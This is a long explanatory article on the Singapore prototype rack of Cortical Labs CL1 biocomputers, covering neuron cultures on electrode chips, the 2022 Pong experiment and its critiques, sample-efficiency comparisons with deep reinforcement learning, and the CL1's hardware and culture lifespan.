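# The Singapore data center prototype that runs on human neurons: 20 CL1 biocomputers

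## How living neurons can be part of a computer

On 6 August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school (NUS Medicine), the data center company DayOne and the Melbourne startup Cortical Labs showed about 80 guests a rack of 20 computers containing living human neurons. NUS Medicine (2026) presents the rack as the prototype of a biological data center, a way to expand AI capacity with much less electricity. Each computer is a Cortical Labs CL1, in which a layer of neurons lives on a chip that can stimulate the cells and record their activity.

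### Neurons on a chip

A neuron is a cell that signals by electricity. It keeps a difference in charge between its inside and outside, and its membrane has tiny channels that open to let charged atoms through. That flow, which BrainFacts' *Neuron Conversations* (2012) describes, changes the voltage across the membrane. If the change is large enough, the voltage shoots up and drops back within a few milliseconds. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the cell to the synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. A stronger input produces more spikes or earlier ones, not bigger ones, so anyone sending information to neurons or reading it back has to use the number, place and timing of pulses.

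Synapses also change with use. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field from the Dresden University of Technology, describes one form of this change, in which a connection grows stronger or weaker depending on when the two neurons spike relative to each other. A stimulus therefore draws a response from the network and also changes the network slightly, whereas a calculation leaves an ordinary processor unchanged.

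For decades, most laboratories took their neurons from dissected rodents because neurons are hard to take from living people. Scientists can now make human neurons from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reset so that they can become any cell type. Cortical Labs turns cells from donated blood into stem cells and then into neurons, according to the Australian magazine Information Age.

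*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, describes how to grow neurons from stem cells and connect them to a chip, which takes about three months. The researchers used chemicals that block certain growth signals to steer stem cells toward becoming neurons of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A different protocol produced neurons of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They froze the cells after 30 or 40 days and kept them in liquid nitrogen. Later they thawed a batch, checked that more than 90% of the cells were alive, and placed them in a tiny drop on a chip coated with laminin, a protein to which neurons cling. For the mixed cultures they used 100,000 cells of each kind. They kept the cultures at body temperature for 60 days and changed half of the nutrient fluid three times a week,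 while the cells grew fibers and connected to one another. Nobody designs these connections, and they differ from chip to chip.

The chip is a microelectrode array. Hon Weng Chong, the founder and chief executive of Cortical Labs, described it in an interview with Thought Economics as essentially a glass Petri dish with titanium nitride electrodes embedded in its surface. When neurons near an electrode spike, the voltage in the fluid around them shifts slightly. The electrode detects the shift, and software records the spike's time and location. The same electrodes can pass a small current into the fluid to provoke spikes. Zhou and colleagues' best settings used a current of 2.5 millionths of an ampere for 40 or 80 millionths of a second in one direction, then for the same time in the other, so that no net charge stayed behind.

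On a chip with 60 electrodes and 200,000 cells, there are on average more than 3,000 neurons per electrode, so a recording shows how active a neighborhood is but not which cells were active. Hogan, Doherty and colleagues (2026) write in *CL API*, Cortical Labs' paper on its control software, that the signal also varies with the distance between cell and electrode, the density of the material between the cells, and the cells' maturity. They chose to give up absolute accuracy for consistency, caring less whether a pulse is exactly 1.1 or 1.2 microamperes than whether it is the same in every trial.

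All of this concerns flat cultures, in which the neurons form a thin layer in direct contact with the electrodes. An organoid is a three-dimensional clump of tissue, also grown from stem cells, whose cells organize themselves into structures that resemble parts of a developing brain. Organoids are structurally more complex than flat cultures but harder to connect to electrodes. The review *Microenvironments Matter* notes that an organoid touches only a few electrodes of a flat array, which record only its outermost layer. The university's announcement refers to "brain-like organoids", but the published CL1 experiments used flat cultures, and results from one kind of tissue do not necessarily apply to the other.

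### One turn of the loop

A culture on an electrode chip is something to measure. To use it for a task, engineers need software that translates in both directions, and Zhou and colleagues write the whole chain as a formula:

y = d(b(e(x)))

The formula reads from the inside out. The input x is a piece of information from the task, such as a sensor reading in a simulated world. Encoding, e, turns it into a pattern of stimulation, which can be written as a table of zeros and ones with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment, where a one means a pulse. The biological step, b, is whatever the neurons do with those pulses, and its result is a recording from the electrodes. Decoding, d, picks out the spikes in the recording and turns them into an output y, such as a move. The simulated world carries out the move, and the software scores the result. The neurons then receive feedback,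 a further round of stimulation whose form depends on the score. The loop is closed because each move changes the situation in the simulated world, and therefore the next x.

Researchers also use cultures in an open loop, without feedback. Hogan and colleagues note that this is often called reservoir computing. The culture transforms inputs into complicated patterns of activity, and conventional software learns to read the patterns. Most of the learning can then happen in the software. The closed loop is more ambitious because its purpose is to get the neurons themselves to change in a useful way.

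Why would b change while e and d stay the same? The encoder and decoder are programs, and the experimenters fix their settings before a run begins. The biological step is tissue. Its "settings" are the strengths of the synapses and everything else about the state of the cells, which nobody can read out in full or type in. Zhou and colleagues bundle them into one symbol, θ, and write the change from one step to the next as

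θ(t+1) = g(r(score), θ(t))

where r is the feedback and g stands for all the processes by which neurons adapt. No one can write g out. The formula records only that the next state of the culture depends on its present state and on the feedback. Zhou and colleagues allow for two more influences, the culture's own previous activity and spontaneous change that needs no outside cause at all. So b drifts whether or not the task is going well, and a changed culture is not yet a culture that has learned. They keep the word "learning" for the case where feedback drives changes that improve the score.

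Holding e and d fixed also makes an experiment interpretable. If the software cannot change and the score rises during a run by more than luck would explain, the neurons must have changed.

This reasoning covers only what happens within the run, though. Zhou and colleagues chose their encoder settings by screening 1,296 combinations, so a good deal of optimization had already taken place in software. The decoder can carry prior knowledge too. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used a CL1 to sort images of handwritten digits. They first recorded the culture's responses to known images and trained a decoder on them, then froze the decoder and switched on the feedback. A high score in such a set-up may be largely due to the decoder. Only the improvement after the freeze can be credited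 to adaptation in the neurons.

### A worked example

In Zhou and colleagues' own task, a simulated agent on a six-by-six grid looks for food, which gives off an odor. At each step, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. Its sensor reads −1 if the odor is strongest to the left, 0 if it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 if it is strongest to the right or behind.

The encoder turns this reading into a pulse rate, which is why the method is called rate encoding. It draws a straight line between a lowest and a highest rate. With 4 and 60 pulses a second, one of the pairs that worked well, the rate for a reading x is

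F(x) = 4 + (60 − 4) × (x + 1) / 2

When x = −1, the fraction is zero and the rate is 4. When x = 0, the fraction is one half and the rate is 4 + 28 = 32. When x = +1, the fraction is one and the rate is 60. In the faster of the successful settings, each step's stimulation lasted two seconds.

| Sensor reading | Odor strongest | Pulses per second | Pulses in two seconds | Matching move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
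| −1 | to the left | 4 | 8 | turn left |
| 0 | ahead | 32 | 64 | move forward |
| +1 | to the right or behind | 60 | 120 | turn right |

All the encoding electrodes deliver these pulses together. In the improved layout, these electrodes are in the middle of the chip, and three other regions, all equally far from the middle, each represent one of the three moves. The decoder counts the spikes in each region during the step and selects the move represented by the region with the most spikes.

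The "busiest" region is the one most active relative to its own resting level, which the software measures just before each episode. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the left, forward and right regions normally produce 100, 40 and 20 spikes in two seconds, and that during one step they produce 110, 50 and 40. The left region has the most spikes but is only 10% above its usual level, while the right region has doubled, so the agent turns right. Without this correction, a region that happened to have more active cells would determine the agent's move nearly every time.

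The same electrodes deliver all three readings, which differ only in pulse rate, while the output depends on where the neurons fire. Nothing in the software connects 4 pulses a second with the left region, so if the agent comes to turn left at the right moments, the culture must have turned a difference in rate into a difference in location.

The feedback is meant to push it there. If the agent has reached the food or moved to where the odor is stronger, the electrodes deliver five short, regular bursts at 100 pulses a second. If it has hit a wall or gained nothing, they deliver pulses at random intervals, and each electrode has a one in three chance of taking part. Either way, the feedback lasts twice as long as the step before it, so one move takes about six seconds in all.

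Neither signal contains the correct answer or acts as a reward the way food does for a dog. The design is based on the free energy principle, a theory that networks of neurons tend to change in ways that make their input more predictable. On this theory, orderly pulses preserve the connections that produced a good move, while noise disrupts those that produced a bad one. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, who chose their feedback on the same grounds, treat the principle as an assumption. That seems right, because cultures could improve under this feedback for some other reason, and we couldn't determine which explanation was correct from a rising score alone.

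The Dresden group compared rate coding with three other codes, in which a stronger input changes the spacing of pulses within a short burst, makes the pulse come earlier, or shifts it within a repeating cycle. Chong called the translation between neurons and computers "genuinely the hardest problem in our field" and described the company's method as one approach among several.

### How this differs from AI on graphics chips

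An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, is made of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, rather than cells. To produce an output, a chip multiplies the input by weights, adds up the results, passes them to the next layer and repeats the process. During training, a program compares the output with the desired one, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. After many repetitions, the developers freeze the weights, and the network answers users' questions. Graphics chips suit both training and use because they can do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The finished network is a file that a company can copy to ten thousand chips in an afternoon.

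Nobody calculates the changes in a culture's synapses, and nobody can save them, restore them or copy them to another unit. Chong told Thought Economics that the cultures learn continuously, in real time, so training and use are not separate stages. He considers this an advantage for tasks where data are scarce and time is short, but it is a drawback for users who need repeatable results. Hogan and colleagues write that the software guarantees the order and timing of operations on the chip, but not "deterministic biological responses".

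The Singapore rack does not run chatbots and could not, because there is no known way to load a language model's weights into living tissue. The scale is also too small. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments many times a second, while the culture in the grid task received one of three readings and produced one of three moves every six seconds. Live Science's *New data center will be partially powered by human brain cells* reported no evidence that biological systems can compete with graphics chips in work such as large-scale AI training. Chong told Information Age that biocomputing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon".

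The technology site Glitchwire describes a project, CL1_LLM_Encoder, that combines living neurons with a language model. It sends the model's current state to a CL1 as stimulation, and the neurons' response influences which word comes next. The language model runs on conventional chips. The encoder, the decoder, the scoring and the simulated world also run on conventional chips in every closed-loop experiment with a CL1.

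## From early neuron cultures to the Pong experiment of 2022

### Early attempts to train a culture

Researchers were training cultured neurons more than twenty years before the CL1 existed. In 2001, Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom grew neurons from rat cortex on an electrode array and trained them with a simple rule. As *Learning by stimulation avoidance* describes it, they stimulated the network at one place until the desired response appeared, which was extra firing in a chosen group of neurons within 50 milliseconds of a pulse. At first the response seldom came in time, but after several cycles it came reliably, even though the network's wiring was random and the experimenters had chosen the input and output sites.

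Others found this hard to reproduce. At the University of Twente, le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten repeated the protocol in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks* (2010). It failed in some experiments but improved the response on average, and it changed the network's connections more than random stimulation or no stimulation did. In *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays* (2006), Wagenaar, Pine and Potter tried several training protocols, some from the literature and some new. The changes they measured were mostly no larger than those that occurred without training.

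Daniel Wagenaar, Steve Potter and colleagues had also built a closed loop in 2005, with a different purpose: to hold a culture's firing at a chosen rate. *Closed-Loop, Multichannel Experimentation Using the Open-Source NeuroRighter Electrophysiology Platform* gives the control rule from a later repetition of the experiment:

new voltage = old voltage − α × old voltage × (measured rate / target rate − 1)

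Software applied the rule every 10 milliseconds to the pulses from ten electrodes, with α set to 0.002. If the culture fired at twice the target rate, the bracket equaled 1 and the voltage fell by 0.2%; at half the target rate, the voltage rose by 0.1%. These corrections built up over several seconds. The loop was closed, but the software made all the adjustments and the neurons didn't need to learn anything.

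### How the cultures played Pong

Cortical Labs became known for an experiment reported in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022). Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected neuron cultures to a simplified version of Pong, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a bouncing ball, and gave the neurons the task of playing it. Their system, DishBrain, was a forerunner of the CL1.

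The team used mouse and human neurons. They took the mouse neurons from the cortex of embryos and put about 800,000 cells on each chip, where the neurons began to fire in synchrony after about ten days. They made the human neurons from stem cells and put about a million cells on each chip, where widespread activity appeared around day 80. The chip, a commercial model from MaxWell Biosystems, had about 26,000 platinum electrodes in an area of eight square millimeters. It could record from 1,024 electrodes at a time, but the team could control only eight separately for stimulation.

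The culture received all its information about the game through those eight electrodes. The choice of electrode represented the ball's height relative to the paddle. The pulse rate represented the ball's distance from the paddle's side, rising from 4 pulses a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 when it reached that side. In pilot studies, cultures had returned more balls when the signal contained more information about the ball's position.

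To move the paddle, the software counted spikes every 10 milliseconds in regions away from the stimulated area. Some regions stood for "up" and others for "down", and the paddle moved in the direction with more activity. Like the software in the grid task, it scaled the counts to allow for regions that were naturally more active. Kagan and colleagues trained no decoder, but in a pilot study an algorithm had helped them choose the layout of the regions by favoring layouts that returned more balls. They then fixed one layout for all cultures.

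The pilots also showed that the filter for false spikes, which can appear when an electrode picks up a nearby stimulation pulse, didn't work well. A chip without any cells could therefore seem to respond to the ball. The team replaced the filter with one that ignored the movement regions whenever the software sent a stimulation command.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same pulses together at a rate of 100 per second for a tenth of a second, and play continued. When it missed, the electrodes delivered pulses at random places and times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. Four seconds of silence followed, and then a new ball set off in a random direction. Each session lasted 20 minutes.

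### How much they improved

Kagan and colleagues compared the cultures with three control groups, over 399 sessions in all.

| Group | What controlled the paddle | Units | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | A culture receiving the game signals and feedback | 11 cultures | 138 |
| Mouse neurons | A culture receiving the game signals and feedback | 9 cultures | 101 |
| No cells | A chip holding only nutrient fluid | 6 chips | 80 |
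| Rest | A living culture receiving no stimulation | 20 cultures | 42 |
| Simulation | Random noise in software | 3 random seeds | 38 |

The experiment's main measure was average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. Only the human and mouse groups improved significantly between the first five minutes and the last fifteen, and in the last fifteen both had longer rallies than every control group. Cultured kidney cells, which don't fire, also showed no learning. More paddle movement couldn't explain the longer rallies, because the simulated paddle moved most and did no better than the other controls.

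The gain was small. Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, a blog post that also examines the Pong results, puts average rally length at about 0.7 to 0.9 hits before learning and 1.0 to 1.1 after it. If every ball is equally hard and is hit with probability p, the average rally is p / (1 − p), so the cultures' hit rate rose from 41–47% to 50–52%. The share of balls missed on the first approach changed about as little, from 50–55% by chance to 48–50%. On this measure, the mouse cultures finished no better than the chips without cells, and chance could explain the difference between them.

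Kagan and colleagues report a probability of about 4 in 10 billion billion that chance alone would produce the human cultures' small improvement. That figure is consistent with a test that treats each session as a separate data point. But the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and sessions with the same culture are probably more alike than sessions with different ones, so the evidence is weaker than that probability implies. The human cultures also began below most of the controls, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a poor start, which Kagan and colleagues suggest may reflect poor control or a kind of exploration.

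A second experiment gives better evidence that the feedback mattered. Over 486 sessions, the team compared three treatments. One group received the usual feedback. A second received no pulses after a hit, and after a miss it got silence for as long as the random pulses would have lasted. For the third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued, so the culture received the ball's position but no feedback. Only the first group's rallies grew significantly longer during the session. By the end, that group was ahead of the other two, and the silent group was slightly ahead of the third. Since the third group received the same kind of position signals, stimulation alone can't explain the improvement.

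Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning across days, and the cultures seemed to relearn the task in each session. The researchers attribute this to the use of cortical cells, which are not specialized for long-term memory.

They also report that human neurons slightly outperformed mouse neurons, which they offer as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. But the cultures also differed in age and preparation, and the experiment was not designed to separate these effects from that of species.

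### Does the result depend on the free energy principle?

The team took its feedback from the free energy principle, as the designers of the grid task later did. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and one of the Pong paper's authors, developed the theory. The theory treats a brain, or a culture, as if it had a model of its surroundings that makes some inputs likely and others unlikely. The surprise of an input o is

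surprise = −log₂ p(o)

where p(o) is the probability that the model gives it. An input with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of about 10 bits. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate directly. Variational free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise, so a system that lowers its free energy also lowers the ceiling on its surprise.

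A system can do this by changing its model to fit the input or by acting on the world so that the input fits the model. Friston calls the combination active inference. Kagan and colleagues used this idea to predict that if every miss led to unpredictable stimulation, the culture would settle into activity that produced fewer misses. In this theory, the words "belief" and "prediction" have technical meanings and don't imply that a culture thinks about the ball.

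They tested the idea by measuring how unpredictable the neurons' own activity was. For groups of neighboring electrodes, they estimated the chance p of a spike in a short time window and calculated the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when a spike has a 50% chance of occurring, and falls to about 0.47 bits when the chance is 10%. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random feedback, as the team had predicted.

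The results from the silent group fit the theory less well. Silence after a miss raised the culture's internal entropy even more than random pulses did, yet the silent group did not improve significantly during the session. If a rise in internal entropy drove the learning, silence should have worked better. The researchers reply that learning depends on how unpredictable the outside stimulation is. Random pulses are the least predictable, followed by silence and then a ball in a random direction, while uninterrupted play is the most predictable. This order matches the three groups' results. The researchers call the findings supportive but "not conclusive", which seems fair, since the theory did less well on the measure they had chosen to test it.

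The improvement in rally length doesn't depend on the theory. Kagan and colleagues themselves note that the effect of the pulses on synapses could also be read as ordinary plasticity. Cognitive Wonderland prefers that explanation, in which random stimulation provides no steady pattern to strengthen.

Another possible explanation comes from Shahaf and Marom's rule that networks change until stimulation stops. A miss in Pong brought four seconds of strong pulses, so a network following this rule would come to miss less often. The silent group counts somewhat against this explanation. For these cultures a miss stopped the stimulation, which should have made misses more frequent, but the group still did slightly better than the cultures without feedback.

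The main experiment can't show which account is right, because the two feedback signals differed in more than predictability. The signal after a miss had twice the voltage, lasted forty times as long and led to a pause. A cleaner test would vary only the regularity of the signals and keep their voltage, duration and number of pulses the same.

### The dispute over "sentience" and "intelligence"

Much of the argument about the paper concerned the phrase "exhibit sentience" in its title. Most people take sentience to mean the ability to feel, so the title suggests that the neurons felt something. Kagan and colleagues defined the word as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require subjective experience. By that definition, a thermostat that adjusts itself to a household's habits might qualify.

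In March 2023 *Neuron*, the journal that had published the Pong paper, printed a letter from 30 scientists titled *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote it, and the others commented and signed. The signatories described a widespread negative reaction among scientists, called it legitimate, and objected to the claim that a single layer of neurons in a dish could "display intelligent and sentient behavior".

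Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023), writing that they had meant the word "sentience" to be deflationary. They said that familiar words, such as "surprise", often have narrow technical meanings in work on the free energy principle, and that they had included a definition. This answers the charge that they used the word without support, but it doesn't make the original paper's title a good choice. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids "sentience" to prevent confusion, because some people use it for mere responsiveness and others for experiences that feel good or bad.

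They replied that "intelligence" has at least 71 identified definitions and that their usage agreed with many of them. This defense is weak because readers need to know which definition applies, and can't learn much about what the neurons did from agreement with many. The reply also proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field agree on shared terms.

They denied setting out to oversell the work. They said they had briefed experienced science reporters, made no claims about cures, and presented complex applications as future work. They conceded that their introduction had left out earlier studies that the critics named, which they said was for lack of space. The omission matters because they had presented their work as the first to establish goal-directed behavior of this kind in a dish, yet the original paper's reference list includes a 2008 paper by Bakkum, Chao and Potter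 with "goal-directed learning task" in its title. They also agreed that misunderstandings shouldn't drive the ethical debate. A definition cannot settle the separate question of whether a culture could have experiences that matter morally.

The reply doesn't discuss how small the improvement was, which others have criticized outside the journal. *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), a post on the blog Cognitive Wonderland, describes the performance as "Better than chance, but otherwise not very well" and adds that the promotional videos show long rallies, which were uncommon in the data. A small effect can still show that learning took place, the paper's main claim, but it is weak support for the word "intelligent". The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones described the results more modestly to the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically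 important) circuit responses".

### Seventy games against deep reinforcement learning

Cortical Labs bases much of its case for biological computing on how quickly neurons learn. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, told the news agency AFP that a machine learning program needs thousands of data samples, while a dog can learn a trick in two or three tries (Medical Xpress, 2022). How much a learner improves for a given amount of experience is called sample efficiency.

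Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, tested the claim by comparing DishBrain cultures with three well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms. These algorithms train an artificial neural network by trial and reward. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each possible action, while the other two, A2C and PPO, directly adjust the probability of choosing each action.

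A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so each program got 70 games, with one rally counting as one game. The researchers trained every algorithm 150 times from different random starting points and compared the results with 174 sessions of human cultures and 110 of mouse cultures. They also gave the programs three kinds of input:

| Input | What the program received |
|---|---|
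| Image | The difference between the two latest frames, each 40 × 40 pixels |
| Paddle and ball | The latest changes in four numbers: the ball's two coordinates and the positions of the paddle's top and bottom |
| Ball only | The ball's height, as one of eight segments, and its horizontal position |

With each of the three inputs, the cultures had longer average rallies than the programs in the last fifteen minutes, or the equivalent stretch of the programs' games. Only the cultures' average rallies lengthened significantly during the session. Results on the other measures were more mixed. For example, with the ball-only input, A2C had a higher share of long rallies than the human cultures in the later period. The human cultures showed the largest relative improvement, but it is easier to score well on that measure after a bad start, and they started with fewer long rallies than any other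 group.

When the researchers let the image-based programs continue for tens of thousands of games, all three algorithms overtook the cultures. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that these cultures improved more in their first 70 games than these programs did. The researchers write that the results "should not be considered surprising", because deep reinforcement learning is known to need many samples. Its networks usually start with random weights and have to learn what the input means from rewards alone.

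Even the narrow claim depends on the inputs, which were not equivalent. The cultures received the ball's position relative to the paddle, so the signal already indicated which way to move. The ball-only input was supposed to resemble this signal most closely, but as described it leaves out the paddle. A program given the ball's height but not the paddle's can't determine whether to move up or down. The paddle-and-ball input also lacks information, because it gives changes in position rather than the positions themselves. The image input contains more of the necessary information, but the program must first learn which of 1,600 pixels matter. The researchers report the extended training only for the image input, so programs using the other two may have failed because they lacked information, not because they needed more games.

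The comparison also depends on which programs the cultures are tested against. Cognitive Wonderland points out that a programmer could write the rule for this version of Pong as a single conditional statement that moves the paddle up if the ball is above it and down otherwise. Given the same signal as the cultures, such a program would need no practice. Khajehnejad and colleagues also tried a program based on active inference and found that it learned faster than the standard algorithms, though its results depended heavily on its settings. Slow learning is therefore a weakness of particular methods, not of silicon chips in general.

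Counting games is also an imprecise way to measure experience. Rallies differ in length, and DishBrain updated the game a hundred times a second, so 70 games contain far more than 70 pieces of information. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they varied the programs' learning rates and the number of examples processed at once, but neither change corrects for differences in the information each learner received during a game.

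The number of games also doesn't show how long learning takes, which matters for practical use. A program can play as fast as its computer allows, and developers can run many copies in parallel. At 70 games every 20 minutes, a culture would need nearly 48 hours of continuous play to complete 10,000 games, but the cells in the Pong experiment did not tolerate sessions longer than an hour and a half.

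## The CL1 of 2025: cells, chip, life support and software

The Pong rig was laboratory equipment that its builders operated themselves, but Cortical Labs wanted a machine that other laboratories could buy and program, with neurons that stayed usable for months. It launched the CL1 in Barcelona on 2 March 2025, and Kagan described it that September in a two-page article in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*. Most of the technical detail comes from the company's specifications, later papers by its staff, and the Dresden group, which used a CL1 but is not part of the company.

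### A simpler chip

The Pong chip was opaque, so researchers couldn't see the cells. It also had no good way to remove the charge that stimulation leaves behind. In New Atlas' *World's first "Synthetic Biological Intelligence" runs on living human cells*, Kagan says this charge built up over long periods and was "pretty bad for the cells". He calls the CL1's chip "basically just metal and glass", and says that for every two microamperes the electronics put in, they can draw two out. Small errors add up, so if the second half of each pulse fell 1% short of the first, an hour of stimulation at 100 pulses a second would leave as much charge on the electrode as 3,600 pulses with no second half.

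The new chip records the culture in much less detail, from about 60 sites instead of 1,024, but gives more control over it, with 59 electrodes available for stimulation instead of 8.

Descriptions of the CL1 give it 59, 60 or 64 electrodes, and these numbers are compatible. *Neural interface*, a documentation page for software that connects a CL1 to a game, lists 64 channels, of which the hardware reserves numbers 0, 4, 7, 56 and 63. In an eight-by-eight grid numbered from zero, 0, 7, 56 and 63 are the corners, so the chip is probably a grid without corners, which has 60 electrodes. The hardware reserves one of these, number 4, probably as a reference for measuring voltage at the others, which leaves 59 for the user.

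The electrode array was an existing technology. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used 60-electrode chips from the supplier Multi Channel Systems for their navigation study, in which cultures steered an agent toward food on a grid. Cortical Labs contributed the box around the chip, which combines the electronics, a small conventional computer and the life support. Because that computer is built in, the CL1 needs "no external compute", as Cortical Labs advertises.

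### From stem cell to working culture

Cortical Labs has two ways of turning stem cells into neurons. One adds small molecules that imitate the chemical signals in a fetus's developing brain. The other directly increases the activity of genes involved in making neurons. Kagan told New Atlas that the second method is quick and yields very uniform cells, but a real brain contains a mixture of cells. The small molecules produce a mixture, though the team often can't tell exactly which cells it contains.

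Zhou and colleagues used small molecules. Their protocol, combined with the company's figure for lifespan, gives this timetable for one culture:

| Stage | Duration | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | 30 days for cortex cells, 40 for hippocampus cells | Turns stem cells into young neurons |
| Storage | As long as needed | Keeps the cells in liquid nitrogen |
| Support layer, in some cultures | Up to 3 days | Grows 70,000 astrocytes over the electrodes |
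| Seeding | About an hour | Places thawed neurons on the chip in a tiny drop, then adds more fluid |
| Removal of dividing cells | One day, a week after seeding | Adds a drug that stops cell division |
| Maturing | 60 days from seeding | Keeps the culture warm and fed while connections form |
| Use | Up to six months, according to the company | Runs tasks |

Astrocytes are brain cells that don't fire like neurons but help keep them healthy. Zhou and colleagues bought theirs as primary cells, which come from human tissue rather than stem cells. In cultures without astrocytes, they put a silicone ring around the electrodes. A batch of young neurons usually includes some cells that can still divide, so a drug is needed to keep these from overgrowing the neurons, which don't divide. Afterward, the researchers switched to a nutrient fluid containing antibiotics and BDNF, a protein that helps neurons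 survive and form synapses.

Even with frozen neurons in stock, a laboratory waits two months for a working culture. To keep a unit in continuous use, an operator must therefore start the replacement two months before the old culture fails, without knowing exactly when that will be.

The mix of cells is also still changing, so two CL1s may hold quite different tissue. The four groups of cultures in the navigation study were mixed and cortex-only cultures, each with and without astrocytes. Kagan told New Atlas that the company was adding more cell types in search of what he calls the "Minimal Viable Brain", the smallest set of biological parts that can process information in a dynamic and responsive way.

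### How many neurons does a unit hold?

Published figures for one CL1 range from 200,000 neurons to 8 million. Schottlender and colleagues, of the Dresden group, give about 800,000 for their experiment with handwritten digits but about 8 million in an earlier survey, which is probably a tenfold error. Discover Magazine's *Brain Cells on a Computer Chip Offer Advanced Medical Treatments* also gives about 800,000. *Living Brain Cells Are Now Running Software*, an article on the programming site Hackr.io, gives about 200,000, the same number as in Zhou and colleagues' protocol for mixed cultures.

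Zhou and colleagues seeded the chip with 200,000 neurons. Their protocol includes no count after the 60 days of maturing, but the number at work by then was probably lower, since neurons don't divide and some die after thawing.

The 800,000 figure may have come from the Pong experiment, in which Kagan and colleagues put about that many mouse neurons on each chip. In its report on the CL1's launch, New Atlas wrote that 800,000 neurons played Pong. The Dresden paper on digits also lists the area of the CL1's array as eight square millimeters, the same as the Pong chip's. The two matches suggest that someone applied the old chip's specifications to the new one. However, Cortical Labs may seed some cultures more densely than others, so 800,000 could still be right for the Dresden group's culture.

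| Basis | Neurons per unit | Neurons in 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex-only cultures in the navigation study, as seeded | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Mixed cultures in the navigation study, as seeded | 200,000 | 4 million |
| Dresden digit experiment and press reports | 800,000 | 16 million |

The first row matters because the navigation study's main results came from cortex-only cultures, which follow the same protocol without the 100,000 hippocampus cells.

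The best-documented estimate for the Singapore rack is therefore 4 million neurons at seeding, if its cultures follow the mixed recipe. Even 16 million would be less than one five-thousandth of the roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Each unit holds its own culture, so the neurons don't form a single network. Any signal between cultures has to pass through conventional electronics.

### Temperature, gas and fluid

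Neurons in a dish have no blood supply, so a machine has to supply what they need and remove their waste. Kagan told New Atlas that the CL1's fluid circuit provides "filtration for waste products, temperature control, gas mixing, and pumps". Kagan, Hogan and colleagues (2026) write in a conference abstract that the circuit adjusts gas levels and temperature automatically. Zhou and colleagues kept their cultures at 37°C in air with 5% carbon dioxide, which dissolves in the fluid and helps keep its acidity steady.

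Laboratories usually keep cultures in an incubator and carry them to a separate instrument for measurements. Each trip cools the cells and can let in microbes. In Lab Online's *Biological computer could revolutionise medical sciences*, Sandra Acosta of the University of Barcelona, who demonstrated the CL1 around its launch, says the machine avoids these "risky and disrupting movements". This is probably its clearest advantage for a biologist.

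The fluid supply is less automatic than the specifications suggest. In the navigation study, Zhou and colleagues used the built-in pump for only one of the four groups. For the other three, they used the CL1 as a small incubator and changed the fluid by hand every day.

| Group | Cultures | How they got fresh fluid | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | By hand, daily | First screening of settings |
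| 2 | 9 | Built-in pump | First screening of settings |
| 3 | 5 | By hand, daily | Follow-up test in one long run |
| 4 | 5 | By hand, daily | Follow-up test in five short runs |

People therefore fed 17 of the 26 cultures, including all ten in the follow-up tests that produced the study's main results. The researchers explain only that the feeding method depended on "culture activity". The pump didn't necessarily fail, and nine cultures used it through thousands of short trials. But the study doesn't show whether a culture on the pump alone would have done as well in the follow-up tests.

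According to *Melbourne biotech launches cloud service powered by living neurons* (2026), technicians at the company's Melbourne site start each working day by topping up the units with a liquid modeled on the fluid around the brain.

### How long a culture lasts

Cortical Labs says that the CL1 keeps neurons alive for "up to 6 months". The specification doesn't give an average lifespan, a failure rate or the point from which the six months are counted. If they are counted from seeding, the neurons spend two months maturing, which leaves at most four for work. In their survey, Schottlender and colleagues repeat the six-month figure for the CL1 but give "a couple of months" as the usual lifespan of cultures in such systems. They list two to twelve weeks for the organoids of FinalSpark, a Swiss company that rents out living neurons over the internet.

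A culture can be alive without being useful. In later experiments by the Dresden group, activity became concentrated in one part of the chip, and the culture's performance fell even after the researchers changed which electrodes they used. They also rested the culture for three hours after each three-hour session. On that schedule, a culture that worked for six months would be in use for about 2,200 hours, half of that time.

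When a culture dies, its replacement has to learn from the beginning. A unit in continuous use needs at least two cultures a year if each works for six months, or three if each works for four months.

### From a line of Python to a pulse

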